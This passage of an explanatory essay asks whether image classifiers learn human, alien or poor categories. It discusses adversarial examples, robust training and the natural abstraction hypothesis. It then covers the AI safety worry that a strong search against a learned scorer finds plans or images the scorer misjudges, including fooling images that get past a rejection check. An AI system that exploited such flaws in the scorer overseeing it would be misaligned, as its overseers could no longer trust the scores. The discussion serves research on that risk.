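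Freiesleben proposes a weaker standard that researchers can test. A part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing it takes away the ability that goes with the concept. Well-known claims about single units do poorly on both conditions. In one study, researchers compared the area of a picture that activated a unit with the area that people had marked as an object, such as an aeroplane. Even in the best examples shown, the overlap was only 30%, and the researchers counted anything above 4% as a match. When researchers removed units in a follow-up study, performance on the affected classes fell by only about 8% on average. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts, but that single units probably don't represent them.

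An alien category, in the weaker sense used here, is a sorting that carries information and that others could reproduce. It doesn't need to meet Boge's standard, and some hidden patterns in photographs qualify. The case for static is much weaker, because most networks don't recognise the noise pictures that another network treats like a photograph. There is therefore little sign of a common non-human category of horse that includes them.

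### A bad copy of the human category

The remaining possibility is that the network has a poor version of our category, which better training would improve. Freiesleben describes one fault such training would have to correct. Even if the network represents a panda's fur as very similar to a gibbon's, the animal's shape should outweigh the fur, but in a perturbed photograph it doesn't.

Robust training seems to correct some of this. A search that starts from static can end in a visible horse with some robust networks but not with a standard one. If the category were simply different from ours, it would be odd for training against small perturbations to bring it so much closer.

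An exchange under issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, was about whether strange categories are bad or just different. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, expected AI systems to become easier to interpret as they started to use human concepts, and to find better, alien ones only when they were far more intelligent than people. Donald Hobson, a commenter, pointed out that networks already did about as well as people on ImageNet but made different mistakes, such as taking dark shiny stone for a sea lion. Hobson thought these mistakes were less inhuman than the ones they made on adversarial examples.

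Shah replied that the networks' simple features, such as detectors for edges, curves and colours, made sense to people, and that their strange high-level abstractions were just "bad". Shah thought these abstractions worked on ImageNet only because engineers had designed the networks for it and because ImageNet is a narrow test.

Hobson then suggested a way to tell whether the networks' concepts are bad or only different. If they are bad because the networks lack data or some other resource, small children should have similarly bad concepts, and all concepts should fall on a single scale from worse to better. If the networks' concepts differ from small children's without being uniformly better or worse, then more than one set of concepts is possible at that level. Hobson thought this would be fairly strong evidence that more than one set is also possible at the level of intelligent adults.

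A difference between a small child and a classifier might come from their experience, because the child has watched things move and picked them up, while the classifier has seen only still photographs. The difference might disappear if a network had similar experience. A match would be easier to interpret, as long as both made the same kinds of mistake and not merely the same number.

Hobson's reasoning also applies to adults, but the results for adults don't fit a single scale. A network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of noise beat people on that kind but fell to about chance on a similar one. Someone who was worse at recognizing objects would do worse on both. Feather and colleagues also showed, using metamers, that making networks more robust doesn't reliably bring them closer to people.

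"Poor" is therefore a fair description of part of the problem. Robust networks' categories are clearly closer to human ones, but on contested pictures the networks still agree with people less often than people agree with one another. That is consistent with Shah's view, because today's robust networks may be only part of the way towards human categories. His view is harder to reconcile with the network that beats people on one type of noise and fails on a very similar one, unless its success comes from learning to remove the first type and has little to do with its categories, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

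### Would different systems find the same categories?

Another commenter had written that the world largely determines which concepts are worth having, so that even aliens would notice trees. Shah agreed, and the reply rests on this claim. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has developed the idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of systems will converge on some of the same abstractions. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information needed for prediction and drops the rest. For example, to predict how a gear will affect the rest of a machine, we need to know its angle but can ignore its atoms.

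Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, accepted this for trees but doubted it for concepts such as betrayal, which depend on how human minds work. Shah answered that early AI systems will have to deal with people and so will need that concept too. Horses are more like trees than like betrayal, so if the hypothesis holds for any concepts, it should hold for horses.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems share abstractions because the systems are similar, not because the world is easy to divide up in one way. Its example is two programs that take the same 6 by 6 grid of squares as input and can turn any square black or white. Both programs have to be short, so neither can list what to do with each square. One is scored on making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other on making a white rim around a black middle. The category "top half" is useful to the first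 program and "rim" to the second, even though both have the same world, inputs and limits.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that differences like these should disappear among systems with fairly general abilities, and that if they didn't, the hypothesis would be false. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they came to use both concepts as their capabilities grew. Less capable systems would use only some of the natural abstractions, and systems with similar senses and goals would tend to use the same ones.

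An image classifier takes in only still pictures and has one goal. That makes it about as narrow as a system can be, so a mismatch with people doesn't refute the hypothesis. But the reply implies that even narrow systems will use categories from a shared set, and the results of Li and colleagues roughly test this. On CIFAR-10, robust features stayed useful under every training method they tried, while non-robust ones often lost most of their usefulness when the method changed. The result for robust features fits the view of the hypothesis's defenders. The critic would expect the result for non-robust features, because these seem to belong to systems that learned in a similar way. The test is limited because all the features came from networks trained with labels.

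### What happens when a program searches for the highest score

AI safety researchers worry about the difference between a network's category and ours because a powerful search can find inputs on which the two differ. Suppose a program generates plans and a trained network scores them. The network's scores might match people's judgments on every ordinary plan but be highest for plans that people would find senseless or terrible, much as a standard classifier gives noise a near-perfect score for "horse". Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, argues that a network that is right about nearly all natural inputs isn't safe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones.

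Searching more plans can make a program much more likely to pick one that the network misjudges. Suppose the network misjudges one random plan in a million and scores every misjudged plan above every sound one. If the program picks the best of 10 random plans, the chance that it picks a misjudged one is about 1 in 100,000. If it picks the best of 10 million, the chance is about 99.995%, even though the network is no less accurate. A search that follows the gradient would need far fewer tries, because each step moves toward higher scores.

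A network can make such errors even when its accuracy on samples is very high. Davis describes an experiment with points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, a network made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. But the border it had learned was shaped like a stretched ball and cut through the spheres in most directions, so some points on each sphere were on the wrong side. A person given each point's distance from the centre would soon notice that it was always exactly 1 or 1.3.

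In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, predicted that gradient descent would keep producing "weird squiggles". He meant places where a learned category departs from the intended one on inputs that look typical to the network. He expected that when people were trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, nobody would yet have a competitive way to train on labelled data without leaving squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also expected that more computing power, within realistic limits, wouldn't remove them.

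Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that classifying every perturbed picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work against perturbations, given a large enough network and enough data.

In 2024, Davis leaned towards Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues had found that perturbations aimed at robust networks also changed what people saw. If every small change that fools a network also changes a person's answer, the network and the person must draw the borders between categories in similar places. Davis, who claimed no expertise, called the result a clue that ironing out the squiggles might be feasible.

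One commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that adversarial training treats symptoms, and that it needs a rule for which changes shouldn't affect the label. The rule is easy for photographs, because a horse is still a horse after every pixel has changed slightly, but there is no such rule for plans, since changing one word can turn a good plan into a disaster. Another commenter suspected that some categories, such as "profitable business plan", have borders too intricate for any robust classifier. Davis replied that networks can learn borders that aren't smooth, and that the problem is with the tools.

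The 2026 results support parts of both predictions. Salvatore and colleagues found some recognisable animals, which fits Christiano's view, but most of their samples from robust networks were unrecognisable, and a network with a robust accuracy of 71% still fails on 29% of test pictures. Reznik and colleagues easily found pictures that robust networks classified confidently but differently from one another. This counts against Davis's more hopeful reading of Gaziv's experiments, because a network can respond as people do to some changes in a picture but not to others.

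None of this refutes Christiano, whose prediction was about networks with enough capacity and data. The CIFAR-10 networks may have had too little of either. Yudkowsky's prediction has partly come true, since companies are now openly trying to build human-level AI and an ordinary gradient search still finds squiggles in image classifiers. His word "competitive" also matters, because the robust network that Mouton and colleagues tested on retinal scans did worse on clean scans, though better on degraded ones. A company that cared only about clean scans would therefore choose the network with more squiggles.

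The dispute would matter less if a system could decline to score anything unfamiliar. But a search for high-scoring images also favors images that get past such a check. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained their digit network to reject fooling images, and the search still produced images that fooled it.
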